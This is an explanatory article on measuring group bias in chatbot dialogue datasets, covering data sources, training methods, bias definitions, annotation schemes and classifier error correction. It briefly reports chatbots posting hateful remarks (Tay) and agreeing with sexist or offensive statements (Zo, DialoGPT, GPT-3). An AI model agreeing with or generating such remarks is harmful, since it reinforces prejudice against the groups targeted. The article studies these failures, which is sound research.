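# Rating dialogue datasets for bias, and whether chatbots trained on human conversation reproduce it

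## Dialogue datasets and how chatbots learn from them

A dialogue dataset, also called a corpus, is a collection of recorded or written conversations that developers use to train or test a chatbot, a program that converses with people in everyday language. Its basic unit is the utterance, what one speaker says in one turn. The first chatbots needed no data. ELIZA, from 1966, used hand-written rules to rephrase the user's statements. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) describes the later turn to neural networks that learn from recorded conversation. These networks needed hundreds of millions of words or more.

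Some of what people wrote to and about one another in dialogue datasets shows group bias, meaning it treats people worse, or describes them unfairly, because of a group they belong to. Rating a dataset for bias means measuring how much of this it contains and summarizing the measurements in a grade such as low, medium or high risk. What we can infer about a chatbot from the grade depends on who was talking in the dataset and how the developer used the text.

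### Where the conversations come from

Social media is the largest source of dialogue data. Researchers collect Twitter posts along with their replies. On Reddit, users answer one another in branching threads within topic forums called subreddits. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) treated each path from a thread's opening post to a last reply as a conversation. They removed replies that matched a blocklist of offensive phrases and skipped many subreddits where they expected offensive content.

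The Cornell Movie-Dialogue Corpus contains short conversations from 617 film scripts. The speakers are fictional, so a bigoted line may belong to a villain whom the film condemns, and that context is lost if utterances are counted individually. In the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other with technical faults and say little about people. Few public datasets contain private messages, since both parties have to agree to share them. The NUS SMS Corpus, a set of text-message conversations, is an exception.

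Researchers also pay people to converse. For the competition described in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) paired crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), gave each a persona of a few sentences ("I have four children") and told them to get to know each other. For *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) had workers play servants, kings and thieves in an invented world called LIGHT.

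The newest kind of dataset records people talking to assistants. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected conversations with 25 models on a website where visitors could compare models side by side. Neither group of users is typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat required no login, which may have attracted people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as test sessions in which users probe the models. The later WildChat-4.8M release also contains activity that was not real conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its daily traffic and used only conversations from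 before September 2024 to avoid most of that activity.

| Kind | Example | Size | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Twitter Corpus | 1.3 million conversations | Serban and colleagues |
| Social media | Reddit, as prepared for DialoGPT | 147 million conversations | Zhang and colleagues |
| Film dialogue | Cornell Movie-Dialogue Corpus | 220,000 conversations | Serban and colleagues |
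| Support logs | Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus | 930,000 conversations | Serban and colleagues |
| Private messages | NUS SMS Corpus | about 3,000 conversations | Serban and colleagues |
| Role-play | ConvAI2, training part | 17,878 conversations | Dinan and colleagues |
| Role-play | LIGHT | 10,777 conversations | Urbanek and colleagues |
| Assistant logs | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | Zheng and colleagues |
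| Assistant logs | WildChat, first full release | 1,039,785 conversations | Zhao and colleagues |

### Four routes from conversation to chatbot

The most direct use of a conversation is to train a language model to predict the next utterance. Zhang and colleagues string the turns together into one sequence of words $x_1, \dots, x_N$. If the first $m$ words are the conversation so far, $S$, and the rest are the reply, $T$, then the model gives the reply the probability

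$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}),$$

which is the probability of each word given all the words before it, multiplied together. Training adjusts the model so that the replies people really wrote become more probable. It does so for every turn after the opening one, which means that every later speaker in a thread, including an abusive one, supplies examples to imitate. A language model that has only learned to predict text, whether conversation or anything else, and has had no training to behave as an assistant, is a base model.

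Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first trained their chatbot, BlenderBot, on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They then fine-tuned it on ConvAI2 and three other crowdsourced datasets, some 460,000 utterances in all. Developers of assistants fine-tune on requests paired with good responses. In the training formula that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use in *Human or Synthetic?*, the model learns to imitate only the response, with the request as context. If a WildChat user typed an insult, a model trained this way learns to reply to it as the assistant did. It therefore makes sense to score the two sides of the conversation separately. Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors of toxic language over WildChat and found that 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of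 chatbot turns were flagged by at least one.

A retrieval chatbot compares the conversation so far with a store of existing replies, usually those in its training set, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. The South Korean chatbot Iruda worked this way. When Roller and colleagues asked people which of two small chatbots they would rather talk to, 67% of the choices went to the retrieval model over one that wrote its own replies. A retrieval chatbot can repeat a hostile utterance from its store word for word. Deleting the utterance from the store guarantees that the chatbot won't return that exact utterance again, but there is no such guarantee for a model that writes its own replies.

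Preference data, the remaining route, records which of several model replies people preferred. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these records to predict which reply people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model now gives to a reply $y$, divided by the probability that the copy gives to it. For a prompt with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, DPO minimises

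$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The quantity falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to the copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Bias can therefore enter through the choice between replies. If raters tended to pick the curter of two answers when the user wrote in a minority dialect, training would push the model towards curtness with those users, even if no reply contained a word that a hate-speech detector would flag.

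It therefore matters who chooses the preferred responses. Zheng and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from only 143 people in Anthropic's widely used preference dataset. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) lists unrepresentative labellers among the method's limits. Increasingly, another model makes the choice. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost at about $1.30 for a human preference example and about one cent for a machine-made example for general helpfulness. The machine-made data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where they tried both.

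From about 2017 to 2021, chatbots typically learned to predict replies using conversations from Twitter, Reddit or film subtitles, and were often then fine-tuned on crowdsourced conversations. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) describe this pattern in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. The common alternative was to retrieve an existing reply rather than generate one.

In 2026, developers start from a base model trained on far broader data, then apply the steps *WildTrace* (2026) lists as typical: fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its makers published all its training data. They trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from the web (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), compared with the 1.8 billion words of Reddit conversations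 used for DialoGPT.

Conversation logs are used later, in fine-tuning and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists WildChat as the source of 302,406 of some 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 30,248 of about 150,000 preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in much of Olmo 3's preference data, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply, so people may not have written or chosen the replies in the WildChat pairs.

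### Why imitation can pass on bias, and why it may not

Suppose 3% of replies to posts about a religious minority in a forum are insults, compared with 1% of replies to other posts. A model that fitted the forum perfectly would give insults the same probabilities, and the training formula would not penalize the difference. Serban and colleagues wrote that models that generate replies word by word "must learn to simulate the behaviour of the agents in the training corpus". A model can also exaggerate such a difference, which researchers call amplification. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) reports a test on LIGHT using conversations where the human replies contained both male and female words. Male words made up 51% of the gendered words in the human replies and 80% in the model's replies to the same conversations.

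Roller and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce patterns from its training data in a different kind of conversation. They gave a small Reddit-trained model the openings of polite ConvAI2 conversations, and a safety classifier (a program trained to flag unsafe language) flagged 12.1% of its replies, compared with 3.8% of the replies people had given in the same conversations. Unsafe language is a broader category than group bias, so this is evidence about how models carry over patterns from training data more than about bias against any particular group.

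The same experiment shows that later training can partly correct the problem. After fine-tuning on the crowdsourced datasets, whose writers were told to avoid toxic and biased language, the model's flagged replies fell to 1.6% in ConvAI2 conversations. In Reddit threads they fell from 17.8% to 9.5%, which is still high. Roller and colleagues add that clean data would not be enough, because generative models tend to copy the conversation they are given and a hostile user can provoke toxic replies.

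Rarity also works against imitation. Of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3,591 for hate, under 0.4%. Content that scarce may leave little trace in a model, though an average over the whole dataset can hide a cluster of hostile replies aimed at one group. (Zheng and colleagues warn that the tool misses a good deal.)

A chatbot's replies also depend on how the developer turns the trained model's probabilities into words. Beam search looks for one of the most probable replies, while random sampling picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) trained a model, HRED, on Twitter conversations, 0.63% of which their classifier had labelled hate speech. The model's rate was 0.65% with random sampling, close to that of the data, but 0.01% with beam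 search. The dataset and training were the same in both cases, so a claim that a model reproduces its data's bias means little unless it specifies the output method.

### Three questions that people confuse

It takes different evidence to determine whether a dataset is biased, whether a model trained on it is biased, and whether the model's behaviour harms anyone. Anyone with the text can score a dataset for bias, even if no model has been trained on it. To find out whether a model is biased, researchers must run it and examine its replies. To establish harm, they must also know who uses the chatbot, what they use it for, and what happens to them.

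The amount of offensive content in a dataset may not match the harm it does. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept the unsafe conversations in their dataset and used flagged messages from it to train a model that detects such content, which requires hateful examples. Zhang and colleagues warned that DialoGPT's output might reflect gender and other historical biases in its data, and they withheld the code for generating replies because of occasional toxic outputs, which reduced the harm any bias in the model could do. Inoffensive sentences can also do harm. Dinan and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, give the example of "I agree with you!" as a reply to a hateful statement. They also argue that looking for causes only in the data is too simple, since design choices can amplify what is there.

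Several parties still want a rating, each for different decisions. A developer decides whether to train on the dataset, which parts to drop, and how to use the rest. Threads too hostile to imitate, for example, might still be useful for training a detector. A publisher decides whether to release the dataset, and with what labels and warnings. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, attached a moderation result to every message. A buyer decides whether to accept the dataset as it stands or ask for repairs first. A regulator may use the rating to judge whether a developer took reasonable care and whether to demand tests of the finished chatbot.

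A single grade suits buyers and regulators best because they have the least time to read the details, but it is also easy to game. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) chose not to combine the results of *SAFETYKIT*, a set of tests for chatbots, into one score because they feared developers would work to improve the number.

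## Deciding what counts as biased content in a conversation

Anyone scoring a dialogue dataset for bias must first decide what to count, and the choice changes how datasets compare. A classifier labelled 0.63% of Henderson and colleagues' Twitter conversations as hate speech and 3.63% as offensive language. For Reddit conversations about politics, the figures were 2.38% and 4.50%. The Reddit rate was therefore almost four times the Twitter rate for hate speech, but only about a quarter higher for offensive language.

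### Six definitions and what they miss

The invented examples below concern "islanders", an imaginary ethnic minority.

The narrowest definition of biased content in common use covers only hate speech, such as "Islanders are vermin and we should drive them out." Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the written policies behind several moderation tools, programs that flag content for removal. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 follows a shared standard that defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". OpenAI's policy covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on traits such as race, gender, religion, disability or caste. Definitions like these capture the most hostile remarks about groups but miss nearly all bias that is politely worded.

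Offensive language is a broader category than group bias. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) counts an utterance as offensive if it is toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a group or an individual, whether or not the speaker intended it to be. "Shut up, you idiot" qualifies, though it doesn't refer to any group. A forum where people swear at each other about football could contain many offensive comments by this definition but very little group bias. Baheti and colleagues therefore had raters also record the target of each offensive comment.

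A stereotype can be a compliment. "Put the islander on reception, they're all so good with people" praises a group, but it assigns someone a job by ethnicity. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) describes 150,000 labels on social media posts, covering offensiveness, intent, the group targeted and the stereotype implied. Models trained on these labels were better at recognizing offensiveness than at stating the implied stereotype, especially when the stereotype shared few words with the post. Definitions of bias differ on whether complimentary stereotypes count. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, define a biased opinion as a negative expression about people based on their social identity, which would exclude the reception remark.

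Slanted wording can be unfair without any stereotype, as in "The islanders have finally admitted that they want their own school," where "admitted" makes a wish sound like a confession. Henderson and colleagues use a definition of bias broad enough to include this: prejudice for or against a person, group, idea or thing, particularly when expressed unfairly. They used a program to score biased wording from 0 to 3. Reddit politics, which had the most hate speech of their datasets, scored 0.146, slightly below Twitter at 0.155 and film dialogue at 0.162. These differences are tiny compared with the variation within each dataset, so I would not rank the three by them, but I see no sign that hateful datasets are also the most slanted. The definition's weakness is that it is broad enough to count a snide remark about a brand of phone.

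Unequal representation is a property of the whole dataset. "The surgeon said he'd call back" is unobjectionable on its own, but a dataset in which every surgeon is "he" and every cleaner is an islander gives a lopsided picture. It is hard to choose what to compare the dataset with. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that many tests of this kind never specify whether the text should match the world as it is or as it should be.

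First-person bias concerns how a speaker treats the person they are talking to. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to negotiate a salary and gets the answer "You could perhaps ask whether there is any room in the budget." The advice is unobjectionable on its own, but it shows bias if the assistant tells users with other names to ask for 15% more. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of cue that can trigger such differences: names and similar surface markers, writing style or dialect, and an identity the user states outright. They note that a model could pass every test of how it talks about groups and still give some users worse medical advice or more hedged career guidance.

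To detect first-person bias, a rater needs a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for the group mentioned or signalled. Recorded conversations rarely contain one, so a rater reading a dataset will usually miss this kind of bias. Researchers instead look for it by testing finished assistants.

### Harmless replies that endorse a biased remark

Most of these definitions are harder to apply in conversation, because an utterance takes part of its meaning from what came before. Sun and colleagues use the term "context-sensitive" for replies that are safe on their own but unsafe in context, such as "I agree with you!" in answer to a hateful statement. Their dataset, DiaSafety, has about 11,000 pairs of a remark and a reply. Raters first judged replies on their own, then reassessed the ones they had judged safe alongside the preceding remark.

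Agreement is only one way this happens. In one of their examples, a user mentions a flight over Cape Verde and the chatbot replies, "I bet the people there are pretty lazy." Without the user's remark, a rater could not tell where "there" is or which group the reply insults.

Baheti and colleagues measured how often people agree with offensive comments on Reddit. In 2,000 threads, five raters per thread labelled whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. The researchers suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment mostly don't reply.

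The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because raters often disagreed about stance, and two votes out of five were enough to label a reply as agreeing. Half the threads were also chosen because a classifier had predicted that their last comment was offensive. But an automated analysis of 5 million threads found the same pattern, with users three times as likely to agree with offensive comments. The chatbots DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

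A rater who sees one utterance at a time will undercount bias most in the threads where most of it occurs. When raters could see the thread, they labelled as offensive 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment.

### Text that looks biased and isn't

Context can also show that an utterance isn't biased. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, as in a quotation. Counter-speech, which answers and opposes hateful remarks, often has to mention them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with expert-written replies. One reply repeats the charge that Jews are greedy to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

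Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxic language, flagged 21% of the replies as hate when set to look for attacks on identity, while GPT-4 flagged 9%. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the kind of mistake matters as much as its frequency, because a developer who deletes everything flagged will lose some of the examples that could teach a chatbot how to respond to hatred.

A group's own use of a slur is harder still to judge, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing one of three slurs and had members of the targeted communities label them. The raters said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group and if the author did not. They often disagreed, and their decisions depended most on whether the use was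 derogatory and on whom the slur was aimed at.

Exempting reclaimed language from the definition of hate does not ensure that a moderation tool will distinguish it from abuse. LlamaGuard 3 follows a standard under which friendly use of such language within a group is not hate, since it demeans nobody, but Chance and Chang found that the tool often flagged these posts anyway. They also added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation tool, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the exception made it more lenient towards real abuse.

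If a dataset doesn't record who was speaking, a rater can't know which case applies. The honest options are to record a verdict for each possibility, as Chance, Pattichis and colleagues did, or to mark the utterance as undecidable.

### Three ways a chatbot fails

Dinan and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, sort the harm chatbots do in conversation into three effects:

- **The instigator effect.** The chatbot starts the harm. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted in 2016 that it hated feminists.
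- **The yea-sayer effect.** The chatbot responds badly to someone else's harmful remark, typically by agreeing. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women :(".
- **The impostor effect.** The chatbot gives unsafe advice. A person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then.

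The instigator and yea-sayer effects involve group bias when the remark concerns a group, as in both Microsoft examples, but they also cover other harms. Dinan and colleagues treat it as instigating when a chatbot tells children that Santa Claus is dead, and a chatbot that agrees with a user's thoughts of self-harm is a yea-sayer. The impostor effect is not group bias in itself. It would become first-person bias if the chatbot gave worse advice to users from some groups, but the 2021 paper excludes differences in how well a system serves different groups.

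In their 2022 paper, Dinan and colleagues widened the definition of the impostor effect to include any false impression of the chatbot's nature or abilities, such as the impression that it is human. This moves the effect further from group bias, so someone rating a dataset for group bias can set it aside and look for the human versions of the other two effects, which are people making hostile remarks about a group and people going along with such remarks.

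### A labelling scheme for conversations

Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*, turned these distinctions into a procedure. Their raters saw a reply to a question and worked through four steps:

1. **Is context needed?** The rater decides whether the reply can be judged alone. If not, the rater sees the question as well, and the reply counts as context-sensitive.
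2. **Does the text express bias or discuss it?** "Software developers always feel superior" expresses bias. A remark about where discrimination against Asians is worst discusses it. If the reply does neither, it is irrelevant and the labelling stops.
3. **Which group is targeted?** The rater writes the answer in free text, so the list of groups can grow.
4. **What attitude is implied?** The choices are anti-bias, neutral and biased. Neutral covers facts and rational discussion without prejudice. Biased includes flattering stereotypes, so the receptionist remark would count.

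The scheme is useful because it keeps the second and fourth steps separate. A reply that discusses discrimination is not necessarily biased, but it can be, since someone can discuss discrimination in order to belittle it.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scheme to 28,343 question-and-reply pairs about race, gender, region and occupation from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. OpenAI's list of traits omits region and occupation, so a sneer at people from one province, or at farm workers, could count as biased under Zhou's scheme but not under OpenAI's.

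| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 12,349 | 43.6% |
| Neutral | 8,307 | 29.3% |
| Biased | 7,233 | 25.5% |
| Anti-bias | 454 | 1.6% |

The 25.5% is not an estimate of how prevalent bias is on Zhihu, because two of Zhou and colleagues' choices push the figure up. They found the pairs by searching for terms such as "regional discrimination" and "housewife", and they labelled a reply as biased if even one of its three or more raters did, to avoid missing anything that might offend.

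The raters needed the question for 38.7% of the replies, and these were also the harder ones for classifiers. Zhou and colleagues report results as F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really belong to the category) and recall $R$ (the share of the category that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, the study's best classifier scored 63.9 on average across the four labels, weighted by the number of examples in each, and 59.9 on biased replies. Random guessing scored 35.2 and 27.0, respectively. A commercial censorship tool from Baidu scored 13.9 on biased replies, which suggests that it was built to detect something else.

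A simpler version of the classifier, given both question and reply, scored 67.8 on replies that make sense alone and 55.6 on context-sensitive ones. Without the question, the scores were 70.4 and 53.3. Including the question raised the score by about two points on replies where raters had needed context, but lowered it by nearly three on the rest. These models were small by present standards, but the result suggests that a classifier given context won't necessarily use it well.

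### One conversation under every definition

Suppose two landlords, Ana and Ben, are chatting online. Ana writes, "My new tenants are islanders. Lovely people, but they never pay on time." Ben answers, "I agree." Ana adds, "My neighbour calls them vermin. He's an idiot." Ben replies, "Even the islanders' own council admits they fall behind on rent more often than other tenants."

| Definition | Ana on late payment | Ben agrees | Ana on her neighbour | Ben on the council |
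|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | No | No | No, but yes if the rater ignores that she is quoting | No |
| Offensive language | Arguable | Only in context, if Ana's remark counts | Yes, towards the neighbour | Arguable |
| Stereotype | Yes | Yes, in context | No | Disputed |
| Slanted wording | No | No | No | Yes: "even", "admits" |
| Unequal representation | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
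| First-person bias | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Attitude in the scheme of Zhou and colleagues | Biased | Biased | Anti-bias | Neutral or biased |

A rater would find bias in 0% of this conversation if counting hate speech, and in 50% or 75% if counting stereotypes. A crude hate-speech detector would flag only Ana's rebuke of her neighbour, the one utterance that opposes prejudice. If Ben were a chatbot, his "I agree" would be a clear case of the yea-sayer effect, but a rater who saw only that reply would not mark it as biased.

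Two rows have no verdicts because the rater can't judge them from one conversation. For unequal representation, the rater would have to check whether islanders appear mainly as bad tenants across the dataset. For first-person bias, they would have to see how Ben talks to an islander.

### Are accurate statements about groups biased?

Raters disagree about whether Ben's last remark should count as bias if the council's figures are right and islanders do fall behind more often.

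The argument for not counting accurate statements as biased is that it is often correct to distinguish between groups. Wang and colleagues give the example of the US military draft, which applies only to men. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They argue that this confuses differentiation with prejudice, and report that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing real differences. A rater who flags every group difference would remove true and useful statements from a dataset, including facts people need to describe discrimination.

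The case for counting such statements as biased is that a true statement can still be used unfairly. Ben's wording makes a difference in averages sound like a defect of a people. Ana goes further by applying a generalization, "they never pay on time", to tenants who have only just moved in. Selection also matters, because a forum that mentions islanders only when discussing unpaid rent could be accurate in every sentence and still teach a model to associate the two. Raters also often can't check whether a claim is true.

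I think the dispute is easier to resolve if the rater separates the claim from what the speaker does with it. Wang and colleagues similarly separate descriptive questions, which facts can answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. A specific, checkable claim ("arrears among islanders were 9% last year, against 6% overall") should not count as bias by itself, but a judgement about an individual based on that figure should. Loaded wording should also count if the definition covers it.

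Some evidence suggests that this separation also helps when a model makes the judgement. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models often default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule, even when they can recognize a relevant difference. Having models identify the difference before deciding what follows from it improved results across four benchmarks and ten models.

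### Do political opinions count?

Henderson and colleagues give the main argument for including political opinions in the definition of bias. They cite the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lists "political or other opinion" among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, and they warn that a widely used chatbot with a subtle slant could sway the public. Sun and colleagues also class taking sides on a sensitive topic as unsafe chatbot behavior. In their example, a user asks what the chatbot thinks of Donald Trump, and it calls him a liar.

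What counts as a sensitive topic varies by region, culture and person, so Sun and colleagues left the category out of DiaSafety. Counting opinions as biased content would also make any dataset of political argument biased by definition, even if the people in it treated one another decently.

The covenant protects people from discrimination based on their opinions, but it doesn't treat the opinions themselves as discrimination. A rater can reasonably count "People who vote for that party are subhuman" as biased if the definition includes political groups, because it attacks people for belonging to one. "That party's tax plan is a disaster" only criticizes a policy. A developer may still want a chatbot that doesn't volunteer views on tax, but that needs a separate score for political slant, because combining it with the score for group bias would make both harder to interpret.

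## Scoring a dataset with word counts, classifiers and model judges

A dataset of a million conversations is too large for people to read, so measuring its bias usually starts with automatic tools. The simplest tools count words from a fixed list. Classifiers learn from human-labelled examples how to sort text, and model judges are language models that follow written instructions. All of these tools make mistakes, which can outnumber the correct detections when biased content is rare.

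### Counting words

*Queens are Powerful too*, cited earlier on amplification, also compares six dialogue datasets by their gendered words. It uses an existing list of male and female words, such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", and counts how often each kind occurs in the training part of each dataset. The male share is $M/(M+F)$, where $M$ and $F$ are the counts of male and female words.

| Dataset | What people talk about | Gendered words, share of all words | Male words, share of gendered words |
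|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | Role-play in a fantasy world | 0.94% | 73.4% |
| Reddit | Anything | 1.32% | 69.76% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Topics from the encyclopedia | 0.076% | 65.9% |
| DailyDialog | Everyday situations | 1.02% | 59.04% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Emotional experiences | 2.07% | 53.45% |
| ConvAI2 | Themselves, in an assigned persona | 1.28% | 50.05% |

The male share shows which sex the speakers mention more. In LIGHT, they use about 2.8 male words for every female one, partly because of the characters that crowdworkers invented for the game. Of these characters, 258 are male, 159 are female and 1,460 have no stated gender. Their descriptions refer to men 1,238 times and to women 439 times.

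Wizard of Wikipedia's 65.9% male share of gendered words is less informative, because only about one word in 1,300 in that dataset is gendered.

The male share also doesn't measure how speakers treat the people they mention. One queen in LIGHT says she spends her days "doing embroidery and having a talk with the ladies". The line is a stereotype, but "ladies" is a female word, so it moves the dataset towards balance. A wife who talks only about cooking for her husband adds a male word each time she mentions him. ConvAI2 could therefore contain a good deal of stereotyping even though its male share is 50.05%, and a high male share could come from harmless conversations about men's football.

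People asked to look for offensive content also missed descriptions that the researchers considered biased. Three annotators examined every LIGHT character description, and just over 2% were flagged by at least one of them. Several that the researchers considered biased were flagged by none, including one of a farmer's wife who is "loyal and loving" but whose husband "only seems to stay with me out of duty".

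Lists of hateful words have a different weakness, because people use the words for many purposes. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a list compiled by internet users that includes "bird" and "charlie". Crowdworkers then labelled about 25,000 of the matching tweets. By majority vote, 5% were hate speech, 76% were merely offensive and 16.6% were neither. Counting every match as hate speech would have overstated the amount in those tweets twentyfold and missed any hate speech that used no listed word.

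### Two tools and four datasets

Davidson and colleagues used the labelled tweets to train a classifier that chooses between hate speech, offensive language and neither. Their program turns a tweet into a list of numbers $x$. Most of these record the words and short phrases in it, weighted so that distinctive ones count for more. Others measure its grammar, reading difficulty, sentiment and length. For each label, a method called logistic regression learns a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ from the examples, and then calculates

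$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w \cdot x$ means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results, and $\sigma$ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The tweet gets the label with the highest probability.

The classifier found 61% of the hate speech in the labelled tweets, and 44% of the tweets it flagged were hate speech. Its mistakes depended on which words a tweet used. It missed a tweet with no slurs that said anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has "no right to be alive in the US", and it wrongly flagged a tweet by a gay man who was delighted to see "an openly queer actor" in a leading role.

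For slanted wording, Henderson and colleagues used a program by C.J. Hutto, who describes its development in a dissertation (Hutto (2018), in *Computing for Social Science*). The early version measures 14 features of a sentence. They include the strength of its sentiment, its expressed certainty, and counts of opinion words, hedges such as "perhaps", and factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows is true ("she realised that..."). It then computes

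$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{14}x_{14},$$

where each $x$ is a feature and each $b$ is a weight. Hutto chose the weights by linear regression, which finds the values that best reproduce a set of known answers. The answers here were the average ratings that 91 people had given to 41 sentences, from 0 for unbiased to 3 for extremely biased.

Those sentences came from five invented news stories about George W. Bush or Barack Obama, and the raters judged whether each one was biased for or against the president. The highest-rated sentence in the outsourcing story, at 1.90, blamed a decision on the president's "unwillingness to stand up to corporate special interests". The ratings did not concern bias about ethnic, religious or other social groups. A plainly worded sentence such as "Islanders don't pay their rent" contains few of the cues the program uses. The score is therefore better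 evidence of slanted wording than of unfairness to groups. *Bias Statement Detector*, Hutto's notes to the released program, likewise describes the program's purpose as measuring bias in news stories.

The program's accuracy is also somewhat doubtful. It explained 85.9% of the variation in the 41 ratings, but a close match is easy to get when fitting 15 numbers to 41 sentences. On 1,029 sentences from real news, a later linear version with revised features explained only 24.5%, and the best of 26 statistical methods explained 31.7%. People also had trouble judging those sentences consistently.

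The later version also has a problem with conversation, where people refer to themselves all the time. Each self-reference, such as "I" or "my", raises the score by about 0.12, which makes sense for news because journalists rarely write "I" in a neutral report. The version that Henderson and colleagues used lacked this feature, though its weights also came entirely from news-like prose.

With these two programs, Henderson and colleagues scored four datasets:

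| Dataset | Slanted wording, mean (0 to 3) | Standard deviation | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.155 | 0.380 | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit politics | 0.146 | 0.380 | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Cornell film dialogue | 0.162 | 0.486 | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu support | 0.068 | 0.323 | 0.01% | 0.13% |

The Ubuntu scores are lowest in every column, as one would expect of people discussing software faults. Ubuntu users often talk about "killing a process", which means stopping a running program, and the classifier labelled this as hate speech. Henderson and colleagues explain in their online supplement that they added a filter to remove such references before arriving at the 0.01% for hate speech.

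A classifier trained on tweets will treat words as if they had their usual Twitter meaning. Henderson and colleagues could correct this case because the mistake was obvious once someone read the flagged text. A false alarm caused by one Reddit forum's slang would be much easier to miss.

### When false alarms outnumber detections

Biased content is often rare. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. When abuse is that rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

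Suppose a dataset of 100,000 utterances contains 500 biased ones, a true prevalence of 0.5%. A classifier detects 80% of the biased utterances and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 400 biased utterances and 1,990 unbiased ones, or 2,390 in total. The estimated prevalence is 2.39%, nearly five times the true figure, and only about one in six flags is correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the true prevalence, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the reported prevalence is

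$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

Solving this for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.0239-0.02}{0.80-0.02} = \frac{0.0039}{0.78} = 0.005.$$

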